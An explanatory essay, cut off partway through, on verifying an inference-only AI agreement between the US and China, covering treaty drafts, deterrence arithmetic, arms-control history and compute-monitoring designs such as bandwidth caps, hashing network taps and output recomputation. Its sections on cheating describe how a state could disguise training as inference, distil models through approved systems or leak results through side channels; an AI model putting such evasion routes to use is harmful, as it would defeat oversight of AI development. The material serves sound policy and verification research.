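# Can a rival trust a state's promise to run AI models but train no new ones?

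## What would an inference-only rule forbid, and why would a rival doubt it?

An inference-only rule is a possible term of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). It would let each state keep running its existing AI models but forbid it to train new frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability at the time. No two governments have agreed on such a rule. The debate centres on the United States and China because most frontier development takes place there and neither is likely to stop while it suspects the other of continuing in secret.

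The rule is appealing because it would let hospitals, software firms and ministries keep using the AI systems they already rely on, which could probably still bring considerable further benefits. In their summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over twenty years. The rule would halt only the development of more capable systems, which many researchers regard as dangerous. Its weakness is that the same chips, in the same buildings, can both run existing models and train new ones.

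### Training and inference

A modern AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. In its most common form, the model receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next. The training software measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Inference is running a finished model, as happens each time a chatbot answers. The model uses the same procedure to turn an input into an output, but its weights don't change.

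Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world. Fine-tuning comes later, is usually much smaller, and adapts the model to a task or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at tasks, such as repairing a program. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Making the attempts is inference, so the rule would permit a large part of a reinforcement-learning run if each operation were judged separately.

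Computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity on any make of chip. The size of a training run is the total number of operations, abbreviated FLOP, which is capacity multiplied by time. One H100 at half its rated speed would need more than sixty years to perform 10^24 operations, while ten thousand would need a little over two days. Anyone who wants to limit training therefore has to watch both the size of chip clusters and the length of runs.

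### Where the line would run

The rule allows a state to run approved existing models, which requires a register of those models, a cut-off date, and some way to identify each one by its weights. It forbids training new frontier models by any method, anywhere under the state's control. Plenty of ordinary work is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, and a rival will see every ambiguity as room to cheat.

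Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft boundaries in unusual detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their draft counts as a training run any process that optimises a model's weights, whether pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They would have preferred to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computing operations instead. The last column below assumes, as they do, that chips run at half of peak speed and use an eight-bit number format, in which the H100 runs about twice as fast.

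| Operations in the run | A new model | A model that predates the agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Only with inspectors' approval | Only with inspectors' approval | One to ten weeks |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Only with inspectors' approval | Forbidden | Ten weeks to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden | More than two years |

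Small fine-tunes are the everyday borderline case. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records changes the weights, which counts as training, but produces nothing a rival need fear. The draft handles such cases with the lower ceiling in the third column. By the authors' count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models and nobody can now recall them, so the draft is meant only to prevent large modifications. A limit on each run would still leave a gap, because ten permitted runs in a row, each starting from the previous run's weights, amount to one run ten times the size. An inference-only rule would therefore have to count the running total for each model.

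Some models may keep learning while in use. If an assistant updates its weights every night from the day's conversations, the data centre that serves it is also training it, as the draft defines training, and the register of approved models is out of date by morning. An assistant that writes notes to itself and rereads them the next day also gets better at its job, but its weights never change. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting and other methods that do not change the weights from their definition of frontier methods. The permitted systems could therefore gradually become more capable even if every party kept the rule.

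Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), involves both inference and training. The teacher only runs inference and may well be on the approved list, and generating a hundred million answers for a student at a declared data centre can look much like serving customers. The student does undergo a training run, but the run's operation count understates the resulting model's capability, because the student benefits from the training the teacher has already had. Here the draft relies on a run's content as well as its size. A state must submit its code and data before any run above 10^22 operations, and inspectors check the techniques against an approved list.

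Research experiments are the hardest case. Developers test new training methods on small models, in runs far below any limit that also spares hobbyists, and the improvements accumulate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations could do what took 10^24 at the start, so a model that was once forbidden could be trained in a run near the bottom of the monitored range. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips, but not applied work such as medical diagnosis. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Without such restrictions, an inference-only rule with a fixed threshold would weaken each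 year, but verifying them requires monitoring what scientists are working on as well as what chips are computing.

### Two published proposals

The MIRI draft is the closer of the two main proposals to an inference-only rule, although it would still allow training new models with fewer than 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto. Within 120 days, every party would move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities open to monitoring. After that, it would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

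The text explicitly allows existing models to run. The commentary lists running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the chips, and it lets private owners keep their data centres if they accept monitoring. But if the coalition's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used, their owner must switch them off.

The rule also rests on a judgement about how capable the existing models are. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that merely running these models could not do much to advance superintelligence, their term for AI far beyond human ability. They added that checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an old one is not doing dangerous research. Their judgement about capability predates the spread of coding agents in early 2026 and is less reliable now as a result. The better the approved models are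 at AI research, the more of a forbidden programme a state could carry out as permitted inference.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, would let training continue under limits. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends under the name Plan A. In it, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and put them all in data centres that each side can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, companies then keep training in the audited centres under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. The companies pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans, and superintelligence arrives only around 2040.

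Existing models stay in commercial use throughout. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would have to publish their architectures and methods, while data centres that serve customers would remain private. Since the essay has all chips going into audited sites, "private" presumably means that these centres would be audited but would not have to publish. Either way, most of the scrutiny under Plan A falls on training. Under an inference-only rule, inspectors would have to focus on inference, because forbidden training at a declared site could only be disguised as inference.

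A freeze is simpler for a verifier to police than Plan A, because any large training run is a violation. Plan A requires someone to judge in advance whether a run will stay under a capability ceiling, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can make that prediction. But under a freeze the frontier stands still, so a cheat can catch up with it. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with Plan A's open projects. That argument does not apply to a freeze, which has no open projects, even if only about 1.5% of existing chips escaped the search, which is the plan's estimate.

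The proposals also differ on time. *Introducing Plan A* treats the collapse of the deal as the greatest danger of going too slowly, and cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a halt that could run for decades. Neither group expects early success. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the Plan A authors put the odds of something like their plan happening at 5 to 20%.

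### How a state could cheat

A state could break an inference-only rule by secretly training models at its declared sites. The verifier would know roughly how many chips there are and where, but would need to find out whether they are serving users or changing weights. Engineers can work on that problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by MIRI, includes among its goals telling inference from training and confirming that only approved models run. It would check random samples from records that the operator has committed to in advance.

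Alternatively, the state could set up a hidden project at an undeclared site, with its own chips, power supply and staff. Instruments at declared sites would not detect it. The verifier would have to discover the project through chip sales records, satellite images, electricity use, intercepted messages or informants. Scher and colleagues write that gathering known chips into monitored facilities gives some assurance, but perhaps not enough if a government sabotages the search on its own territory. They expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips.

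Blocking one route to cheating does little to block the other. Perfect monitoring at declared sites would push a determined cheat towards a hidden project, and even if inspectors could find every hidden chip, the state could still cheat with its declared chips, which are far more numerous. A state could also combine the two routes by using approved models at a declared site to produce training data for a hidden student model, or to do research for the hidden project, without running any forbidden operation at the declared site.

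### Where the two governments stand

In September 2026 David Sacks, the technology investor whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser at the start of his second term, rejected such a bargain with China, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The remark reverses "trust, but verify", the Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote in arms talks with the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone disputes that trust is lacking, and both proposals assume it is.

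The part about verification is more doubtful. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and other institutions had concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could be ready to verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Sacks's "can't" is close to right for 2026, since Scher and colleagues themselves think today's chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be off. But the evidence doesn't show that two determined governments couldn't build a way to verify the rule.

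Beijing criticised the American calls for a slowdown that month, but the two governments kept talking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the Beijing summit of May 2026 and ranks them among the summit's most important results. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two sides announced a formal dialogue. It was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two sides could not agree on a name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements; the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents.

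Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

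Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm meeting that left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved.

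The one concrete result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He mentioned no inspections, training limits or separate session of the new dialogue. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China was probably many years behind in chips. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

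That gap would give each side reason to want proof that the other was obeying an inference-only rule. The rule would let whichever country had the better models on the cut-off date keep them, so it would not give China the enforced tie that *Introducing Plan A* supposes it would welcome because it is losing the race. China would have the stronger motive to train in secret, since it would need to catch up. If Bessent is right about the chips, the United States would be better able to train in secret and extend its lead.

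Five days after the summit, a group that includes American and Chinese scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might supply such proof. They discuss how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that another country can check, and they group the methods of checking by whether they rest on oversight, proof or infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

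## How sure must a rival be before it can hold back?

If the United States and China both signed an inference-only rule and meant to keep it, each would still have grounds to doubt the other. Governments lie and change their minds, but part of the doubt would remain even if both were honest and each knew exactly what the other wanted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself to a promise it will later have good reason to break, because no authority above states can enforce it.

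### Why sincerity is not enough

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Yet neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated contact often solves this kind of problem, because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. It doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot may not be alive to punish the other.

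Fearon also argues that no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. The advantage is a state's chance of winning if it strikes first minus its chance if it strikes second, and the costs are measured as a share of what the two sides are fighting over. For example, if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 70%, and a war would cost the two sides a combined 20% of the stakes, then under any division at least one of them would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that many wars fit this extreme case, and points out that European leaders in July 1914 didn't reason this way even though they believed strongly in striking first. He thinks a large first-mover advantage usually leaves fewer workable deals rather than none.

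Under an inference-only rule, a secret training run is the equivalent of a surprise attack. Each government might prefer a mutual halt to a race, but prefer even more to train alone while the other waits. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A government that suspected a hidden training project would likewise have a reason to act early, on weak evidence.

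A state cannot prove what it will want next year, but it can let others monitor what it is doing now. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can make its compliance visible by giving its rival enough access to its territory. If the rival would notice a violation at once and could respond, it wouldn't need to trust the state's promise. It is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough.

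### Certainty, adequacy and timely detection

AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* states that under Plan A each party must be sure that the other isn't training models beyond the agreement. If "sure" means certain, no inspection system can meet that standard. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that verification cannot remove all doubts about violations. Analysts piece together incomplete data, and political leaders then judge whether the evidence amounts to a violation.

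In the 1970s, American governments asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which put more weight on on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traced the change to military doctrine. Officials who asked for adequate verification thought small shifts between two huge arsenals hardly mattered, while those who asked for effective verification saw value in even a marginal lead. By the same logic, a government that expects a small lead in AI to be decisive will demand far more from inspectors than one that expects rivals to catch up.

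After almost forty years of arms control, SIPRI concluded that a verification system could be workable only if its standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Congressional Research Service describes the American test in nearly the same terms. This standard, called timely detection, allows a verifier to miss many violations that aren't militarily significant. For example, a laboratory that quietly exceeded its fine-tuning allowance would break an inference-only rule without threatening anyone. A secret run to train a frontier model would be significant, and the verifier would have to find it in time to respond.

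How early a rival must detect a violation depends on breakout time, the period between the start of the violation and the point at which it gives the cheat a decisive advantage. Detection and response together must take less time than that. This was easy with warships between the world wars because they took years to build, mostly in the open. The Washington and London naval treaties could therefore rely on spies and newspapers, and contained no inspections. A trained model is harder because its owner can copy it within hours. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

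### The chance of detection that deters cheating

A verifier doesn't have to catch every cheat if the risk of being caught stops states from trying. Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the chance that the verifier does. Count honest compliance as zero. The expected value of cheating is then

(1 − p)G − pL

and it is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control inspections in general.

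| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the loss | 20% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% |
| Four times the loss | 80% |
| Nine times the loss | 90% |
| Ninety-nine times the loss | 99% |

The chance in the right-hand column covers the whole life of the project and counts only detection early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose a hidden project needs twelve months to reach a decisive lead and the rival needs five months to respond. The verifier then has seven months to find the project. If it has a 10% chance of doing so in any given month, its chance of finding the project in time is 52%, well short of the 80% required when G is four times L. Reaching 80% would require a monthly chance of about 20%.

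Avenhaus also models a violator whose gain grows steadily until discovery. If a full undetected year would be worth four times the penalty, the violator breaks even after three months, so a violation that inspectors reliably find sooner isn't worth attempting. The steady gain is a simplification, because a half-finished training run may be worth very little and a finished one a great deal. In that case, the verifier would have more time while the run was unfinished, but none once it finished.

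False alarms slightly raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because an honest state that may be punished anyway has less to gain from honesty. If G is four times L and an honest state faces a 5% risk of a false accusation that would cause it a loss of half L, the required chance of detection rises from 80% to 80.5%. False alarms have a larger effect on the verifier's willingness to keep checking. In Avenhaus's model they also harm the verifier, so a verifier that expects compliance would rather stop checking, and once it stops, the state gains by cheating. He finds that the verifier can avoid this by announcing in advance how sensitive its checks will be and credibly committing to that. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule would serve the same purpose.

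### What a cheat stands to lose

The most believable part of L is that the rival would resume training, since it would want to anyway. The rival might also sabotage the hidden site or impose sanctions, such as cutting off chip supplies. Coe and Vaynman include air strikes and invasion among the possible responses. The Congressional Research Service lists milder ones, starting with a diplomatic complaint that gives the other side a chance to explain itself or stop.

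If a rival responds to cheating by resuming training, the cheat loses only what it gained from the halt compared with an open race. A government that expected to win the race would lose little. An American administration that shared Bessent's view that China is many years behind in chips might not see the agreement's collapse as much of a punishment, so China would need to threaten it with something else.

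The rival also has to act on the violations it finds, and the record of doing so is poor. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the process. Under the deterrence condition, if the rival responds to only nine in ten of the violations it detects, and an unpunished cheat keeps its gain, the required chance of detection rises from 80% to 89%. If the rival responds to only half, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating.

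The harder problem is the size of G. If the first state to build a far more capable model could hold its lead indefinitely, G might be a hundred times any penalty the rival could realistically impose. The winner might also be beyond punishment, as in the gunslingers' case, so the rival could inflict L only before the winner succeeded. Daley adds that a leader who expected such a prize would have no reason to accept monitoring.

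But G is smaller than the prize, because a hidden project may fail. If the project has a one in ten chance of success, a prize worth forty times L gives a G of only four times L. So anything that slows a hidden project or makes it less likely to work, such as a shortage of chips, helps deter it.

Coe and Vaynman argue that even an enormous temptation to cheat need not rule out a deal, provided that monitoring does not itself weaken the inspected state. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a violation at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off militarily, and both sides would have saved the cost of the race. Monitoring never needs to be quite perfect, because both sides gain from the deal. But the assumption that the rival could respond as fast may fail for AI. After several years of an inference-only rule, its training teams would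 have dispersed and its methods would be out of date, so it would respond more slowly than a state that had never stopped. That is a reason to let each side keep a restart plan ready.

### What an alarm or a silence tells the rival

The deterrence condition describes the inspected state's choice, but the verifier must also decide, given its monitors' latest report, whether to keep holding back. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 10% chance that the other side is cheating. Its monitors raise an alarm in 80% of cases where there is cheating and in 5% of cases where there is none.

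In a thousand such cases, the state would be cheating in 100, and the monitors would raise the alarm in 80 of those. It would be honest in the other 900, and the monitors would raise a false alarm in 45. Of the 125 alarms, 80 would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 64%. The monitors would stay silent in the remaining 875 cases, 20 of which involve cheating, so silence lowers the probability to about 2.3%. The table compares this system with one that detects only 30% of violations and has the same rate of false alarms.

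| | Monitors detect 80% | Monitors detect 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms per 1,000 cases | 80 | 30 |
| False alarms per 1,000 cases | 45 | 45 |
| Probability of cheating after an alarm | 64% | 40% |
| Probability of cheating after silence | 2.3% | 7.6% |

With the weaker system, most alarms are false, and silence barely changes the verifier's mind.

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what the rival would lose by being wrong. Let H be its loss if it holds back while the other side cheats, and V its loss if it abandons a deal that the other side was keeping. Holding back is the better choice when the probability of cheating is below V/(V + H). If H is twenty times V, the limit is 4.8%, so the rival must be a little more than 95% sure. Only the stronger system's silence meets that standard. If H is ninety-nine times V, the rival must be 99% sure, and a single silent report from either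 system isn't enough.

The verifier's starting suspicion matters as much as the quality of its monitors. A verifier that starts with a 50% suspicion of cheating is still at 17% if the stronger system detects nothing, and at 42% if the weaker one detects nothing. The starting suspicion should also depend on how well monitoring deters cheating. If undetected cheating is worth four times the penalty, a 30% chance of detection deters nobody, and a verifier that knew this could not justify starting at 10%.

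Repeating a weak check can make up for its low detection rate. Five reports in a row that find nothing from the 30% system bring the probability of cheating down to about 2.4%, almost as far as one from the 80% system. But this holds only if each check has an independent chance of detecting a violation. A satellite that misses an underground hall in March will probably miss it in April for the same reason. Repetition also increases the risk of false accusations, and over five rounds an honest state has a 23% chance of facing at least one.

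A verifier shouldn't abandon the agreement at the first alarm, because more than a third of such alarms would be false even with the better system. A second, independent check of the same quality would settle most cases. If it also raised an alarm, the probability of cheating would rise to 97%, and if it did not, the probability would fall to 27%. Daley therefore wants any agreement to include a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious findings. A false alarm can even lead to war, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

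### Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure their rivals

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom give each other open access because inspectors see more than they came to check. In a workable deal, inspectors must see enough that the inspected state would expect to be caught cheating, but not so much that the verifier would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes a range of inspection regimes meets both requirements, but when none does, the states go on arming even though both would have preferred a deal.

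Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only intrusive inspection would have reassured rivals. Britain resisted inspection largely because it would have exposed how few arms Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that British guarantees of its security were worth little. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 had a similar flaw. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union survey each other's territory from the air to calm fears of surprise attack. As SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts, it would also have given the United States the list of bombing targets it lacked.

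Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer sites, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments knew such a system could miss some violations and judged the risk acceptable.

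AI data centres have features of both the battleship and the aircraft factory. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve a bank, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run, including how fast a state can mobilise its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. Keeping military work out of the monitored buildings would ease the conflict but create a class of buildings that the verifier couldn't enter.

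### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties reinforce one another, so improving one part of verification can worsen another. He considers an agreement under which each country declares its large training runs and lets the other monitor them, which is weaker than an inference-only rule. If analysts get better at detecting undeclared runs from power use and chip records, they can also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. They can also store the data and analyse it again with next year's models. The inspected state fears the worst and hands over less data. The verifier is then less sure, and those of its own officials who dislike the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful.

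The test ban negotiations of 1963 show how the last step works. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, rather than seismology. Opponents of a ban also stressed that a state might muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on disputed assumptions about geology and construction. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

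Some demands for verification are not sincere. SIPRI recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads, and his chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would refuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks get their way at home mainly because the conflict between transparency and security is real, and keeps each state from offering inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. Insincere demands and a real conflict can both be present in the same negotiation, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government that calls AI limits unverifiable sees a technical problem or just doesn't want the limits.

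The best reply to Daley is that engineers can design monitoring to disclose only the facts that both sides have agreed to share, a case Harack (2026) had made four months earlier in *AI Verification*. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but a program that both sides have examined line by line can check private records and report only whether they follow the rule. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried the basic method with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, running jointly inspected code on data that each party kept from the others. Harack thinks existing commercial tools are probably good enough to start with, but he wouldn't rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes stronger devices and a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

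Daley wants much the same thing, which he calls filterability, but he doubts that anyone can yet deliver it against a hostile state. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, and notes that this falls far short of covering a whole treaty. No filter can limit what intelligence agencies work out from satellite images, hiring and company publications. He suggests that the two countries test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden, as an international group of scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That group took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

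Filtering suits a question with a short answer, such as whether a declared cluster ran only approved models. It helps much less in the search for undeclared sites, because an inspector who suspects that a warehouse or a military base contains a hidden cluster has to look inside and will see whatever else is there.

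## Could inspectors tell inference from training at a declared data centre?

Inspectors at a declared data centre can't tell training from inference by looking at the racks, which look the same during both. Readings of power, temperature and memory use can help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by MIRI, mentions a demonstration in which an AI inspector used them to sort jobs into training and inference. But most of these readings come from the chips, and the owner controls what the chips report. Designs meant for rival states therefore focus on the data sent through the cables, because training and inference send very different amounts.

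### Why training needs more communication

A frontier training run spreads its work over thousands of chips in many racks. At each step, every group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates an adjustment to each weight. The groups then combine their adjustments so that they all start the next step with the same model. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, one set of adjustments takes up about a terabyte, and a run needs thousands of steps. Developers link the racks with special high-speed cables to move this much data quickly. Clymer gives the cables' speed as about 400 gigabytes a second in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on monitoring inference. At that speed, a terabyte crosses in two and a half seconds.

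Text inference requires far less data to pass between racks. A rack that holds a complete copy of the model can answer requests on its own, so only the questions and answers have to enter or leave it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words and take up about four bytes each. A quarter of a million tokens therefore take up about one megabyte, a millionth of the terabyte that the racks exchange in one training step.

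### Bandwidth limits

The simplest measure is to make the connections between racks too slow for training. Inspectors would have the operator remove the high-speed cables and fit each remaining link with a device that caps its data rate.

Clymer uses Google's figures to work out how low the cap could go. In late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks at about 100 per rack, and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is some 185 million tokens a second, or about 6,200 per rack, which is 25 kilobytes of text. (The essay puts the flow at 12 billion tokens a second per rack, which must be a slip, since its final figure is 20 kilobytes.) A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would allow four times the average traffic. At that speed a one-terabyte model would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to enter or leave a rack. A conventional training run that had to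 exchange a terabyte a thousand times would take more than 300 years.

The cap may be too tight, though. Google's average covers all its chips, including any that were training or idle. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume 2,000 tokens a second for each chip in a fully used inference cluster. A rack of 100 such chips would put out about 800 kilobytes of text a second, eight times the cap. They also note that chat services usually send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, which would raise the flow to 40 megabytes a second unless the operator removed it inside the rack. A busy site would probably need a cap of a megabyte a second or more, which would give the verifier less protection.

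| Data rate per rack | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second (training cables) | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second (ordinary copper link) | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

A working cap proves that the racks are not exchanging data on the scale of a conventional frontier run. Inspectors would learn nothing from it about what the data contain, and it would block services that handle video. It also would not prevent a training run small enough to fit inside one rack. Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, a rack of 100 H100-equivalents would take about twelve days to perform 10^23 operations and four months to perform 10^24. One such rack could therefore break the draft's rules, although it would fall far short of a frontier run.

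Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining, so bandwidth limits alone may not be enough. Clymer expects training would hardly slow down unless inspectors added stricter checks.

### Network taps and fingerprints

The stricter checks begin with a reliable record of what went in and out. A network tap supplies one by copying the signal on a cable. The verifier can't keep the copy, which would contain customers' questions and the operator's secrets, so the tap computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the data, and sends only that. Changing even one bit of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the traffic from a particular minute, the operator must hand over data that match that minute's hash, so it can't rewrite its records.

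Each side would suspect the tap itself. The operator would fear that it leaked secrets, and the verifier would fear that the operator had tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues, whose paper the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, designed a gateway that contains no chip that both sides have to trust. The gateway does three things to traffic leaving the data centre:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hold arbitrary values. The replacement values are random numbers that both sides generate together, so that neither can choose them.
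2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre.

A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else went out. The splitter is just two strands of glass fused together, so either side can check it under a microscope. Avoiding shared chips is sensible because, according to the MIRI design, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

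Nobody had built the Oxford gateway when the paper appeared in April 2026. Its designers had simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have already built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed, but those are made for customers who trust them. Taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange.

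The taps prove that the operator's records of the tapped cables are complete and unaltered. They don't show whether the traffic came from permitted work, and they don't stop a forbidden computation inside the building. They are meant to make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. This works only if there is no other way out, but data could also leave through radio waves, sound or small fluctuations on the power lines. The MIRI design therefore calls for guards, sensors and a watched perimeter. It aims to keep leakage below a few kilobits a second, because reaching zero would be far harder. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. But the conclusion of a research experiment might fit into a few kilobytes, so this defence protects much better against leaks of trained models than of research findings.

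### Output recomputation

Hashes become useful when somebody checks the data behind them. The operator declares which model it is running, the verifier picks recorded requests at random, and a separate computer reruns them on the declared model. If the new answers match the recorded ones, the recorded answers came from that model. A model still in training would normally give different answers, because its weights keep changing.

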